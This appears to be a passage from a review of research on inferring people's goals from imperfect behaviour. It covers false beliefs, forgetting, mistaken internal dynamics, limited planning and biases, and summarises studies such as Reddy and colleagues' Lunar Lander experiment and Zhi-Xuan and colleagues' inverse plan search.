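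The model works like the café calculation. It assigns the student a utility for each truck, a small utility penalty for each step and an initial belief about the far spot. He corrects that belief based on what he sees and chooses his steps by the noisy-rational rule. The observer then computes a joint posterior over utilities and initial beliefs.

Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for food carts. They knew which carts he liked best and had to judge where the carts stood by inferring from his path what he had seen. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones, and the table gives the correlation of each with people's ratings.

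| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the person's motion only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model in which the student always knows where the trucks are cannot represent him being mistaken, so it fails at inferring his beliefs. More important for inferring goals, it is also clearly worse at inferring his desires, because it cannot explain that he walked round the building hoping to find Mexican food. A model with no penalty for walking does similarly badly. If walking took no effort, the student might look round the building whatever he expected to find, so the trip would reveal little.

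The motion-cue model adds up features such as whether the student moves towards a truck, with ten weights fitted to people's answers. It doesn't represent the student's mind, yet it predicts the belief ratings about as well as the full model. The belief ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that people reason about minds in the way the full model describes. The main evidence comes from the desire ratings and from the cart experiment, where the motion-cue model did much worse even with 48 fitted weights.

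Small changes in the layout also shifted people's belief ratings but barely affected their desire ratings, as the full model predicted. This fits the trade-off between belief and desire, because a longer trip around the building requires a firmer belief to justify it.

Like the figures for the animated dot in the maze, these figures measure only agreement with human judges. The experimenters also left out five scenarios that did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. Baker and colleagues suggest that people might assume others plan well even in areas where people plan badly. A model that matched human judges could then make the same mistakes.

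*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." A hundred participants watched a player collect keys and open doors to reach a gem. The model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.93 for the player's goal and 0.92 for the belief sentences. A simpler model, in which the player always moves closer to the gem, reached only 0.17 and 0.04 because it could not account for trips to fetch keys. The player in these puzzles knows what every box contains, and only the participants are uncertain. The experiment therefore tests how people work out what someone knows, but it does not test how they infer false beliefs.

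### Beliefs distorted by forgetting

False beliefs can come from forgetting as well as from misleading or incomplete evidence. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models people who reason correctly from a faulty memory, like someone who searches the wrong places for a phone because they have forgotten where they left it.

Their test uses simulated users in a T-shaped maze. A user starts in a corridor and can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, such as a ball. She earns a reward for reaching the arm of the T that holds the same object. At every step, she forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ, then forms her belief from the remaining memories by Bayes' rule. Because her belief can fade without new evidence, the ordinary one-step update no longer works, and the model has to recompute the belief from the whole remembered history each time.

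Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of θ, so the users behave in ways that suit their memories:

- With θ = 0, a user looks once and goes straight to the correct arm.
- With θ = 0.4, she collects extra sightings before she leaves. A single sighting survives three rounds of forgetting with a probability of only 0.6³, or 0.22. After three sightings in a row, the chance that at least one is still there three rounds after the last is 0.37.
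- With θ = 0.7, she sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- With θ = 1, she doesn't bother to look and picks an arm at random.

An observer who assumed perfect memory would misread some of these users. When a user who has already seen the ball goes back to the room, the observer would naturally conclude that she wants something in it.

To estimate θ from her moves exactly, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the corrupted memories she might have, and their number explodes with time. *Nested particle filtering* replaces this sum with a sample. The observer keeps a set of candidate values of θ and, for each one, a set of simulated memories. After every move, the algorithm does four things:

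1. It applies one round of forgetting to each simulated memory, at the rate that the candidate θ implies.
2. It works out the belief that a user with that memory would hold.
3. It calculates how probable the user's actual move would be under that belief.
4. It raises the weight of the memories, and of the values of θ, that made the move probable.

Across eleven true values of θ, with five random seeds for each, the estimate's average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and by 95 per cent within 78. After 100 steps it was about 0.009. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the observer took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because users with different memories often make the same moves.

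These conditions are very favourable. The true θ was always one of the eleven values that the observer considered, and the observer interpreted the behaviour with the same model that had generated it. The observer knew the layout of the maze, the reward, the form of the forgetting and everything the user saw, so only θ and the state of the user's memory were unknown. The experiment therefore recovers a limit on memory, but it does not test whether an observer could infer the goal at the same time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for forgetting is probably too simple for real people.

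An assistant that knew where the goal was, but had to estimate the user's forgetfulness (θ), learned to leave users with a θ of 0.3 or less mostly alone. It gave moderately forgetful users more help, often by reminding them of what they had seen. It told users with a θ of 0.9 or more where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

### When actions do not do what the person expects

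At 36 kilometres an hour, a car needs roughly 7 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 25 on packed snow. A driver who believes she can stop as quickly on snow as on dry asphalt brakes 7 metres before a stop line and stops 18 metres past it, in the middle of the junction. An observer who assumes she knew the true stopping distance would infer that she wanted to stop there, whereas an observer who accounts for her false belief would infer that she wanted to stop at the line.

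Her idea of what each action will cause is her *internal dynamics model*. In the planning formula it affects only the average over next states, which now covers the states that she expects instead of those that will really follow. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for learning this model from behaviour. Their planner follows the noisy-rational rule with α = 1. P(a | s) is the chance of action a in state s, and Q takes the place of expected utility:

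Q(s, a) = average, over the next states s′ that the person expects, of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

R is the reward function, γ an exponential discount factor and V a smoothed version of the best Q available in a state.

Engineers usually learn how a system responds by recording a state, an action and the state that followed. That doesn't work here, because the outcome the driver expected never happened and so appears in no recording. Reddy and colleagues infer it indirectly, in these steps:

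1. They record what the person does on several tasks whose goals the observer already knows, such as landing a craft at a marked spot.
2. They give each task its own Q, because the goals differ, but make all the tasks share one internal dynamics model, because the person is the same.
3. They adjust the Qs and the shared model until the recorded actions become as probable as possible while each Q stays consistent with the planning equation. If δ is the amount by which a Q violates the equation, the method minimises −Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ δ², where ρ sets how heavily violations count.
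4. They then hold the learned model fixed and apply it to tasks whose goals the observer does not know.

In the last step, the observer can infer a reward function by running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the person's internal dynamics in place of the real ones. Alternatively, an assistant can help the person directly, without inferring a reward function. When she presses a button, the assistant works out what she expects to happen next and takes the real action that comes closest to producing it.

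Reddy and colleagues credit Rafferty and colleagues with earlier work that inferred students' misconceptions from their moves in educational games. Rafferty and colleagues chose among a fixed list of candidate models, whereas Reddy and colleagues' method can also estimate continuous quantities, such as how fast an object will fall.

### Why the observer needs tasks with known goals

Suppose a user moves a dot along a corridor with a left and a right button, and she keeps pressing left. She may want to reach the left end and understand the buttons, or she may want to reach the right end and think the left button moves the dot right. If she always chooses the button she thinks is better, both explanations predict the same presses, however long the observer watches. If the observer has asked her to go to the right end, only the second explanation fits. On later tasks, the observer can then take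 a left press as a sign that she wants to go right.

A strange action can come from a strange reward or from a strange belief about what the action does, and an observer who is free to adjust both can nearly always find a combination that fits the behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes from earlier theoretical work that an observer generally cannot infer both a reward function and a behavioural model from behaviour alone, so every method must either assume the behavioural model or learn it from other data, such as tasks with known goals. Economists face a version of the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes both people's preferences and their beliefs about the consequences of their actions among the things economists try to infer from choices.

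The food-truck model did not need known goals because it had much less to infer. The far spot could hold one of two trucks or nothing, the observer knew what the student could see at every step, and once the student saw the spot, they knew what it held. An internal dynamics model can be far less constrained. On a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, a full table of what the person expects each button to do has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, and the method assumes she never corrects any of them from what she sees.

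Watching a user pursue one known goal is not enough to infer what she believes her actions do. If the observer has seen her head for only one target, a model in which every button she pressed leads straight to that target explains all her behaviour. Observing several tasks rules this out, because the same beliefs about the buttons must explain her moves towards different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the model so that the user expects only outcomes that some real action could produce. She may then mistake one button for another, but she cannot expect to jump across the grid. They note that their method could in principle learn from tasks with unknown goals, but in practice this usually made it too hard to find the user's actual beliefs about what her actions do.

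### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first checked the method on simulated users whose internal dynamics they had set. According to the appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, the first test used a 7-by-7 grid on which any of the 49 squares could be the target, with 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. One user's internal model scrambled the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while another's scrambled them differently in different parts of the grid. The learned model became more accurate with more training tasks, and the uniform scramble was much easier to learn. Assuming that the user expected only outcomes that are really possible helped with the uniform scramble but had mixed effects with the varying one.

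The second test used a mistake seen in a classic study of how people think objects move, in which participants tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. The simulated user steers a point to a target and believes that each key press moves it a fixed distance, but each press actually changes its speed. After five presses to the right from a standstill, she expects the point to have moved 0.05 units. It has moved 0.10 and is still travelling at 0.05 units a step, so it overshoots the target, swings back and forth around it or leaves the field. The method recovered both of her false beliefs from her failed attempts, namely that the keys set the speed directly and that there is no inertia.

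The third test is the most directly relevant to goals. Reddy and colleagues returned to the grid with the uniform scramble and compared three ways of inferring the reward. They scored each method by how much true reward a new agent collected when it pursued the inferred reward.

- Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, failed to learn the reward.
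- A method that estimated the reward and the internal dynamics at the same time did better than an agent acting at random, but still much worse than the new method.
- The new method, which learned the internal dynamics first from tasks with known goals, led to accurate rewards.

The same demonstrations were thus quite sufficient if the observer knew how the user misunderstood the controls, and nearly useless otherwise. Joint estimation gave a weak result, as the corridor example would suggest. However, the simulated users planned almost perfectly given their mistaken beliefs, which is what the method assumes.

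### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested whether real people fit that assumption by having 12 participants play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a craft between two flags without crashing. The flags could be in any of nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. After some practice, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The order varied between participants because improvement during play could have distorted the comparison.

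The researchers had no formula for the game's physics, so they drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters and looked for those under which people's play would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, and people's play was best explained by a speed slower than the real one. Players acted as if the forces on the craft, including gravity, were weaker than they really were, and they often hit the ground too fast.

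With assistance based on the slower model, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. The craft's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and players made 84 control actions a minute instead of 18. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The improvement shows that the assistance worked, but it is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues point out that a person's true internal dynamics can't be observed, so they treat the success of the assistance as the main sign that the model is accurate. But the assistance also slowed the craft, which makes the game easier for anyone, whatever they think about gravity. The study had no condition in which the game simply ran more slowly, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the slower speed and how much from correcting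 for the players' beliefs.

The result also provides little evidence about individual differences. The assistant for each participant used a model learned from the earlier participants, and the appendix reports that each person's own play led to the same model, so the study found one misjudgement that the players shared. The study also did not test whether an observer can recover an unknown goal from real people's play, because the assistant inferred only where the craft should be at the next moment. The evidence that learning internal dynamics helps to recover a reward comes from the simulated grid.

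Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for the internal dynamics outside the grid, and they expected larger models to need better ways to rule out false solutions. Zhu and colleagues mention a 2020 model by Kwon and colleagues in which people have an imperfect internal model of their surroundings but remember everything. The users in the T-shaped maze, by contrast, understand the maze but forget what they saw. A person can easily have both problems, and an observer would then have to decide how much of each mistake to attribute to memory and how much to misunderstanding.

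A learned internal dynamics model also may not represent what a person believes about the physics. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who understand the real physics perfectly might still plan with a simplified version because they lack time for the full calculation. The Lunar Lander players could have known quite well how fast the craft would fall but been unable to work out the consequences quickly enough. This distinction may not matter for predicting their next move or inferring where they want to land. It does matter for helping them improve, because a physics lesson would help only the players who have the physics wrong.

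## Limited planning

If the Lunar Lander players understood the physics but ran out of time, they failed at planning. People can't consider every possible future, because the number of futures multiplies with each step ahead, so they consider only some. An observer who assumes that a person considered them all may conclude that she wanted an outcome she failed to foresee, or that she rejected a reward she never noticed.

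Researchers use words such as "myopic" for several different limits. Four of them need separating, because the same behaviour can imply different goals under each:

- *A fixed planning horizon*: the planner considers only the next few steps and gives no value to anything after them.
- *Steep exponential discounting*: the planner considers the whole future, but each further step of delay removes a large fraction of an outcome's value.
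- *A limited search budget*: the planner examines a limited number of possible situations, acts on the best partial plan she has found, and searches again when it runs out.
- *Neglect of exploration*: the planner may look far ahead, but she doesn't allow for what she could learn on the way.

### A small reward now or a larger one later

Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 at step 1 or wait for a reward of R at step 5, and she takes the 1. If she discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.6 per step, the later reward is worth 0.6⁴ × R, or about 0.13R, to her at step 1. She would have waited if this were more than 1, so we can infer that R is at most about 7.7. But if she plans only as far as step 3, she doesn't consider the later reward and would take the 1 whatever R is, so we can't infer from her choice how much she values the later reward.

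Random error doesn't change this. Under the noisy-rational rule with α = 1, the three-step planner takes the 1 with probability 0.73 for every value of R, so the observer's posterior for R is the same as the prior.

The observer usually doesn't know which kind of planner she is. Suppose R is equally likely to be 5 or 50, and she is equally likely to be the discounter or the three-step planner. Without noise, both would take the 1 if R is 5, but only the three-step planner would take it if R is 50. Seeing her take the 1 therefore lowers the probability that R is 50 from a half to a third. An observer who assumed she was the discounter would lower it to zero.

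Changing the size and timing of the later reward separates the two planners:

| Later reward | Discounter with factor 0.6 | Planner who looks as far as step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at step 3 | worth 0.72, takes the 1 | worth 2, waits |
| 5 at step 5 | worth 0.65, takes the 1 | out of view, takes the 1 |
| 10 at step 5 | worth 1.30, waits | out of view, takes the 1 |

The three-step planner is thus the more patient of the two over short delays and the less patient over long ones. She can also change her mind, which an exponential discounter never does. Suppose she has to choose between a reward of 1 at step 3 and a reward of 5 at step 5. At first she sees only the 1 and heads for it. By step 3 she can also see the 5, and she switches to it if she can still change course. Hyperbolic discounters switch the other way, to the smaller, sooner reward.

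An assistant would also need to treat these people differently. Telling the three-step planner about the reward at step 5 might change their choice, but the discounter has already taken that reward into account.

### Ten lunches at the same café

Someone can plan years ahead and still ignore what she might learn. Suppose a woman will eat ten lunches near a new office. A familiar café is worth V to her each time. An unfamiliar one is worth 8 each time if it suits her and 2 if it doesn't. She thinks the probability that it suits her is 0.4, and one visit would tell her whether it does. The expected value of a lunch there is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4.

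If she allows for learning, she knows that she can go back to the familiar café after one bad lunch. Trying the new café first is then worth

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (2 + 9V) = 33.2 + 5.4V

compared with 10V for never trying it. If V is 5, the two come to 60.2 and 50, so she tries it. She would eat at the familiar café all ten times only if V were above 7.2. If she neglects learning, she simply compares V with 4.4 and stays with the familiar café whenever V is higher.

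An observer who sees her eat ten lunches at the familiar café, and assumes she took learning into account, will therefore conclude that V is above 7.2, when it could be as low as 4.5. The error grows with more data, since after a hundred such lunches the observer's lower limit rises to 7.9, because a good planner would have gained even more from one trial visit.

Evans and Goodman studied planners with limits of this kind in a 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. Evans treats a short horizon and the neglect of information as separate limits. For each, he compares two estimates of a restaurant's utility to the planner, one that assumes optimal planning and one that allows for the limit. He reports that a modified form of inverse reinforcement learning can recover the true preferences in such problems.

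Psychologists use *bandit tasks* to study how people choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they have to discover. In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, Zhang and Yu found that a Bayesian learner that forgets best predicted people's choices from one trial to the next. This does not show that the model can recover what people value.

### Search a little, act, search again

A planner with a fixed horizon has no basis for choosing a move when the only reward lies beyond that horizon. If a gem is twenty steps away and she looks five steps ahead, every move seems equally worthless to her, so the model predicts that she will wander at random. Real people usually have some sense of which way to go. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models planners who have this sense and a limited search budget.

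Their planner uses a version of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each situation s that it could examine next a score f(s), which adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the distance that remains. The estimate is called a heuristic. Ordinary A* always examines the situation with the lowest score, but people don't rank their options perfectly, so the model chooses at random:

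P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

A situation that looks one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be examined next at γ = 0.1, but only about 7 times less likely at γ = 0.5.

After examining each situation, the planner may lose patience. In the main experiments she carries on with a probability of 0.95 and stops the second time she doesn't, so she examines 38 situations on average. The path to the last one becomes her plan, even if it ends well short of the goal. She follows it without further thought until it runs out or something unexpected happens, then searches again.

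The observer has to infer her goal along with a series of plans that nobody can see. The algorithm, *sequential inverse plan search*, samples the possible plans by particle filtering, as Zhu and colleagues sampled corrupted memories. Each particle combines a guess about the goal with a guess about the plan. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws particles from the prior over goals.
2. When the person moves, it checks whether each particle's plan covers that step. If a plan has run out, it runs the planner again to extend it.
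3. It gives more weight to the particles whose plans fit what the person did. An allowance for errors in observation keeps a single surprise from eliminating a particle.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops unlikely ones. It can also try out goals close to where the person is now, or a new plan from the point where an old one went wrong.

The posterior probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that share it. This procedure takes much less computation than ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, because the observer plans only as far as the imagined person has. The ordinary method has to solve the whole problem for every candidate goal before the person makes her first move.

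### How often the search model finds the goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm in four domains. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to a destination. In Doors, Keys & Gems, a player collects keys to reach one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker pursues one of 20 sets of attacks on up to ten servers.

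They compared it with two noisy-rational observers. One computed its policies by sampling states at random, up to 250,000 times. The other received the paths in advance and concentrated on the states along them. No observer could do this in practice, but it ensured that the policies reached the goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

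| Domain | Goals | States | Inverse plan search | Noisy-rational, random states | Noisy-rational, paths given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The observer that sampled states at random did no better than guessing in the gems and intrusions domains, largely because its calculations did not converge. That failure reflects how much computation full planning requires and is little evidence about whether people plan that way. The observer given the paths in advance is the better comparison for the behavioural model, and by this stage it ranked the true goal first more often than inverse plan search in every domain.

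Inverse plan search does have two advantages over it. With the gems, inverse plan search found the goal earlier, ranking it first in 74 per cent of problems after a quarter of the path, compared with 44 per cent. It was also more confident in the true goal in every domain but Taxi. In Block Words, for example, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.90 after three quarters of the path, compared with 0.45. It is more confident because it places the randomness in the planning and assumes that a person follows her plan faithfully, so a few moves can be strong evidence for the plan and therefore for the goal.

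These conditions also favoured the search model, because it had generated the suboptimal paths with the same settings that the observer assumed. When the simulated players stopped searching sooner, after examining about 8 situations instead of 38, accuracy on the gems fell from 0.73 to 0.53. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because such erratic behaviour reveals little about any goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran the algorithm on paths from five people, 30 from each. It ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of cases with the gems and 73 per cent with the words, against 33 and 20 per cent for guessing. This tests whether the algorithm can recover people's goals, but the sample is small. The main results do not include a noisy-rational observer on the same paths, so they don't show how much the model of limited search contributed.

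### A player who locks herself out

The case for modelling limited search is strongest when a plan fails irreversibly. Suppose a player in the gem puzzle has one key. The red gem lies behind two doors, one after the other, and two more keys lie behind a side door. A yellow gem lies in the open nearby. To get the red gem, the player has to open the side door first and collect both keys. Instead, she uses her key on the first of the two doors and gets stuck at the second.

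Suppose she loses 1 point for each move and 50 for getting stuck. If she wants the red gem, the best plan takes 14 moves, so opening the red door and getting stuck leaves her 36 points worse off. If she wants the yellow gem, opening the red door only wastes 2 moves. At α = 0.125, a very noisy setting, a noisy-rational player would choose the red door over the best plan with probability 0.01 if she wanted the red gem and 0.44 if she wanted the yellow one. The observer therefore concludes, at odds of 40 to 1, that she wanted the yellow gem, and assuming less noise makes this error worse.

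Her move makes sense in the search model. A heuristic that measures distance and ignores doors makes opening the red door look like progress, and a search that stops early never reaches the other door. Suppose a player who wants the red gem opens the red door 7 times in 10, while a player who wants the yellow gem opens it 1 time in 20. The odds are then 14 to 1 that she wants the red gem.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people a path of this kind. As soon as the player opened the first door, the 18 participants in the analysis and the search model both favoured the red gem, although the participants could tell that she would never reach it. In the noisy-rational model, the red gem became less probable and the yellow gem more probable, because the yellow gem was the only one she could still reach without a key. This happened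 even at the noise level that best matched people's judgements, α = 0.125.

Detours cause a milder version of the problem. In one path from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the player sets off without a key she needs and later turns back for it. The noisy-rational observer still favoured the wrong gem after she turned back, because it assumes random errors that make a player fairly likely to undo her last few moves. Across ten paths, six of them with detours or failures, the correlation with eight people's judgements was 0.89 for the search model's probabilities and 0.51 for the noisy-rational observer's.

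### Misspelt words and dropped blocks

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how far ahead they look. Alanqary and colleagues added two such mistakes to the search model. At each step, the person may confuse her goal with a similar one, and she may later correct herself. She may also slip, carrying out an action she didn't plan. Alanqary and colleagues illustrate the difference between a slip and a planning failure with the example of someone who leaves home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, the step was probably a slip, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, she probably hadn't thought of the keys.

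The goal confusions were tested in Block Words. In one animation, a player who wants to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer" and then corrects the order. When the stack read "paer", people were confident that the word was "pear", and the full model also gave "pear" a high probability. The noisy-rational model rated "reap" as more likely than "pear", since "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

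Each experiment used 16 paths. The full model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 for the gem puzzle and 0.86 for Block Words, higher than any of the simpler models. But models with only action errors matched people slightly better on slips in the gem puzzle. The noisy-rational model also did well on short-sighted plans in Block Words, probably because the player had to undo only one or two moves, which random error can explain. A model of limited planning thus helps an observer most when mistakes take many moves to undo or can't be undone.

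These correlations again measure only agreement with human judges, who don't always understand the mistakes they see. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether a mistake had occurred, participants noticed 81 per cent of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70 per cent in Block Words, but they correctly identified slips in Block Words only 20 per cent of the time. People can apparently infer a goal well without being able to say what went wrong.

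Later models keep only parts of this approach. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes the need for a fixed list of goals. When someone puts an "i" on an "n", for instance, the observer can propose "pink" as a possible word. The person in this model still searches only a limited amount at each step, but chooses among actions by the noisy-rational rule. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) returns to full planning with random error, and acknowledges that this leaves out limits like those Alanqary and colleagues model.

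### Things left out of the plan

A plan can reach all the way to the goal and still fail because the person ignored something along the route. The attention biases in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* work in this way. A driver first forms a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it, and then plans perfectly within that picture. Each picture has a value:

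value = expected reward from acting on the picture − number of objects in it

She chooses a picture with probability proportional to exp(value + bias), where the bias makes her more or less likely to include a certain kind of object.

Suppose that overlooking a patch of ice would reduce her expected reward by 5. With no bias, the odds that she includes it are e⁴, or 55 to 1. With a bias of −10, they are 400 to 1 against. If overlooking the ice would reduce her expected reward by 100, she would almost certainly include it even with a bias of −50. A bias is therefore hard to infer when the object is dangerous enough, because it barely affects behaviour. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered biases about traffic cones and ice well but was less accurate about parked cars, which end the trip with a penalty of 100.

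The same study also tested whether changing a driver's reward could explain her behavior when she actually overlooks ice. The observer knew her true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice, as well as adjust her discount rate and two kinds of random error. No combination reproduced her driving. She crossed two patches of ice about equally often, whereas the best-fitting imitation mostly crossed only one, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. At least in this case, an observer could tell that the model was missing something by comparing its predictions with her driving. Because the observer knew the goal throughout, the study does not show how well an observer could infer the goal and the bias together.

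### Budgets that vary between people

In the search model, one setting describes everyone's persistence. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a separate distribution of budgets for each person or group:

P(action) = sum over budgets b of P(b) × P(action | reward, b)

Some models of limited planning use reasoning methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer. Computing the answer for a budget of 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller budget, so the observer can consider all of these budgets with little more computation than the largest one requires.

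They illustrate the idea with someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the path to the orange star is no longer than before but is harder to find, and she goes to the blue star. A limited planning budget can explain this change, but the noisy-rational rule cannot, because it depends only on what each option is really worth.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method in three settings that test different things. In simulated mazes with five exits, the method had to infer both the agents' budgets and the value they placed on each exit. It predicted 44 per cent of their moves in new positions, compared with 20 per cent for a noisy-rational model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors came from wrong values for the exits. If so, the method recovered the planning limit much better than the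 goal.

Their second test is about real people's intentions. In a game with nearly 47,000 rounds, a speaker saw three colours and had to describe one of them so that a listener could pick it out. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will understand the words. The right answer is known, so the game shows directly whether a model of limited reasoning helps to recover what someone meant. It made almost no difference:

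| Model of the speaker | Speaker's colour identified |
|---|---|
| Words taken literally | 83.3% |
| Random error, fitted by players' skill | 83.9% |
| Limited budget, fitted by players' skill | 84.0% |
| Random error, fitted by difficulty | 83.5% |
| Limited budget, fitted by difficulty | 82.7% |

Jacob and colleagues point out that even the literal model receives all three colours and does well, which leaves little room for improvement. The inferred budgets were still informative, because stronger players appeared to reason about their partner more often than the weakest ones did.

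For chess, they assumed that every player wants to win and predicted the next move. Their model was right 44.2 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best alternative that also searched ahead and 42.1 per cent for one that only imitated players' moves. The inferred budget grew with the player's rating and with the time allowed per move, as it should if it measures how much people think. But because the goal was assumed, the chess results can't show that the method can infer goals correctly.

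### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

A person's planning depth may also vary within a single task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the depth depend on the situation, because people in the experiments it cites planned less far ahead under time pressure and stopped following a line of thought when it led through a large loss.

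Kim and colleagues start from *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which trains two models against each other. One learns a reward that separates people's moves from simulated ones, and the other learns to act to earn that reward. Their method trains several simulated planners on one shared reward. Each planner adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another network learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. Because the planners estimate the reward beyond their horizon instead of ignoring it, we could still learn something about R from a choice of 1 now over R later, unlike in the strict three-step case.

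The data come from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The planners looked 2 to 10 steps ahead on the road and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead on the highway. The table shows how often people took the action to which each method gave the highest probability, in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method, no horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
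| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth varies between episodes | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying people's actions, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Letting the planning depth vary within an episode, rather than only between episodes, improved accuracy by 3 percentage points for the crossing and 4 for the highway. The comparison is fair because both versions use the same planners. However, the most accurate method in the table doesn't model goals or infer a reward. It learns which action people tend to take in each situation. As with the smoker, predicting people's actions accurately doesn't prove that a method has found their goal.

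It is also unclear how much the inferred depth reflects the person. More impulsive participants shifted their depth more when a vehicle was near, but this correlation was clear only on the highway, where the measured shift was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model. More anxious participants varied their depth less, but this correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for task score.

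Kim and colleagues inferred goals similar to those from the standard method. The rewards representing those goals correlated at about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway, not far below the agreement between repeated runs of either method. Perhaps the standard method had already inferred the reward fairly well and was wrong mainly about how people act on it. But both methods could share an error, which the correlation can't rule out without an independent measure of what the participants valued.

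## Inferring goals, beliefs and biases together

So far the observer has mostly known which failing to look for. An observer who doesn't know this might see a woman walk past the turning to one doughnut shop and stop at another. She may have given in to temptation on her way to a café, she may not have known about the first shop, or she may prefer the second shop's doughnuts. Each explanation implies something different about what she wants for lunch. Evans and colleagues built their 2016 model for this situation, in which the observer has to infer the goal, the beliefs and the bias from the same few actions.

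### Five unknowns, one posterior

The observer has to infer the five unknowns introduced earlier: the person's initial beliefs, the utility of each restaurant to her, her planner type, the strength of her discounting (k) and her noise level (α). Her planning combines the earlier formulas for false beliefs and for discounting:

EU(belief, a, d) = average over s of [U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(next belief, a′, d + 1)]

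If k is zero, she doesn't discount, and if her belief puts all its weight on the true state, she has no false beliefs. The possibilities the observer considers therefore include a well-informed, consistent planner.

Each restaurant gives the woman two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later. This lets the model represent food that is tempting up close. Suppose a doughnut gives 8 at once and −4 afterwards, while a café meal gives 2 at once and 6 afterwards. Without discounting, the meal is worth 8 in total and the doughnut 4. With k = 1, when she can have either immediately, she values the doughnut at 8 − 2 = 6 and the meal at 2 + 3 = 5, so she takes the doughnut. Five steps earlier, she valued the doughnut at 0.76 and the meal at 1.19, so her preference reverses even though the two are always equally close.

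Evans and colleagues use a prior in which the unknowns are independent and every value within a fixed range is equally likely. They then replace each continuous quantity with a grid of values and calculate the posterior exactly on that grid by going through every combination. With three restaurants, one uncertain belief, three planner types and five grid values for each remaining unknown, there are 3 × 5⁹, or nearly 6 million, combinations. Reusing intermediate results keeps the calculation manageable on a small street map, but each additional bias with five settings multiplies the number of combinations by five.

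### Writing the planner as a program

Evans and colleagues wrote the model in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. WebPPL programs can make random choices, and the language includes general methods for inferring which choices probably led to a given outcome. The planner consists of two short functions that call each other. The first picks an action by the noisy-rational rule. The second calculates an action's expected utility, calling the first to predict what the person will do next.

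A modeller can add a bias by changing a line or two:

- To turn a naive planner into a sophisticated one, the second function asks for the imagined next action at delay 0 instead of d + 1.
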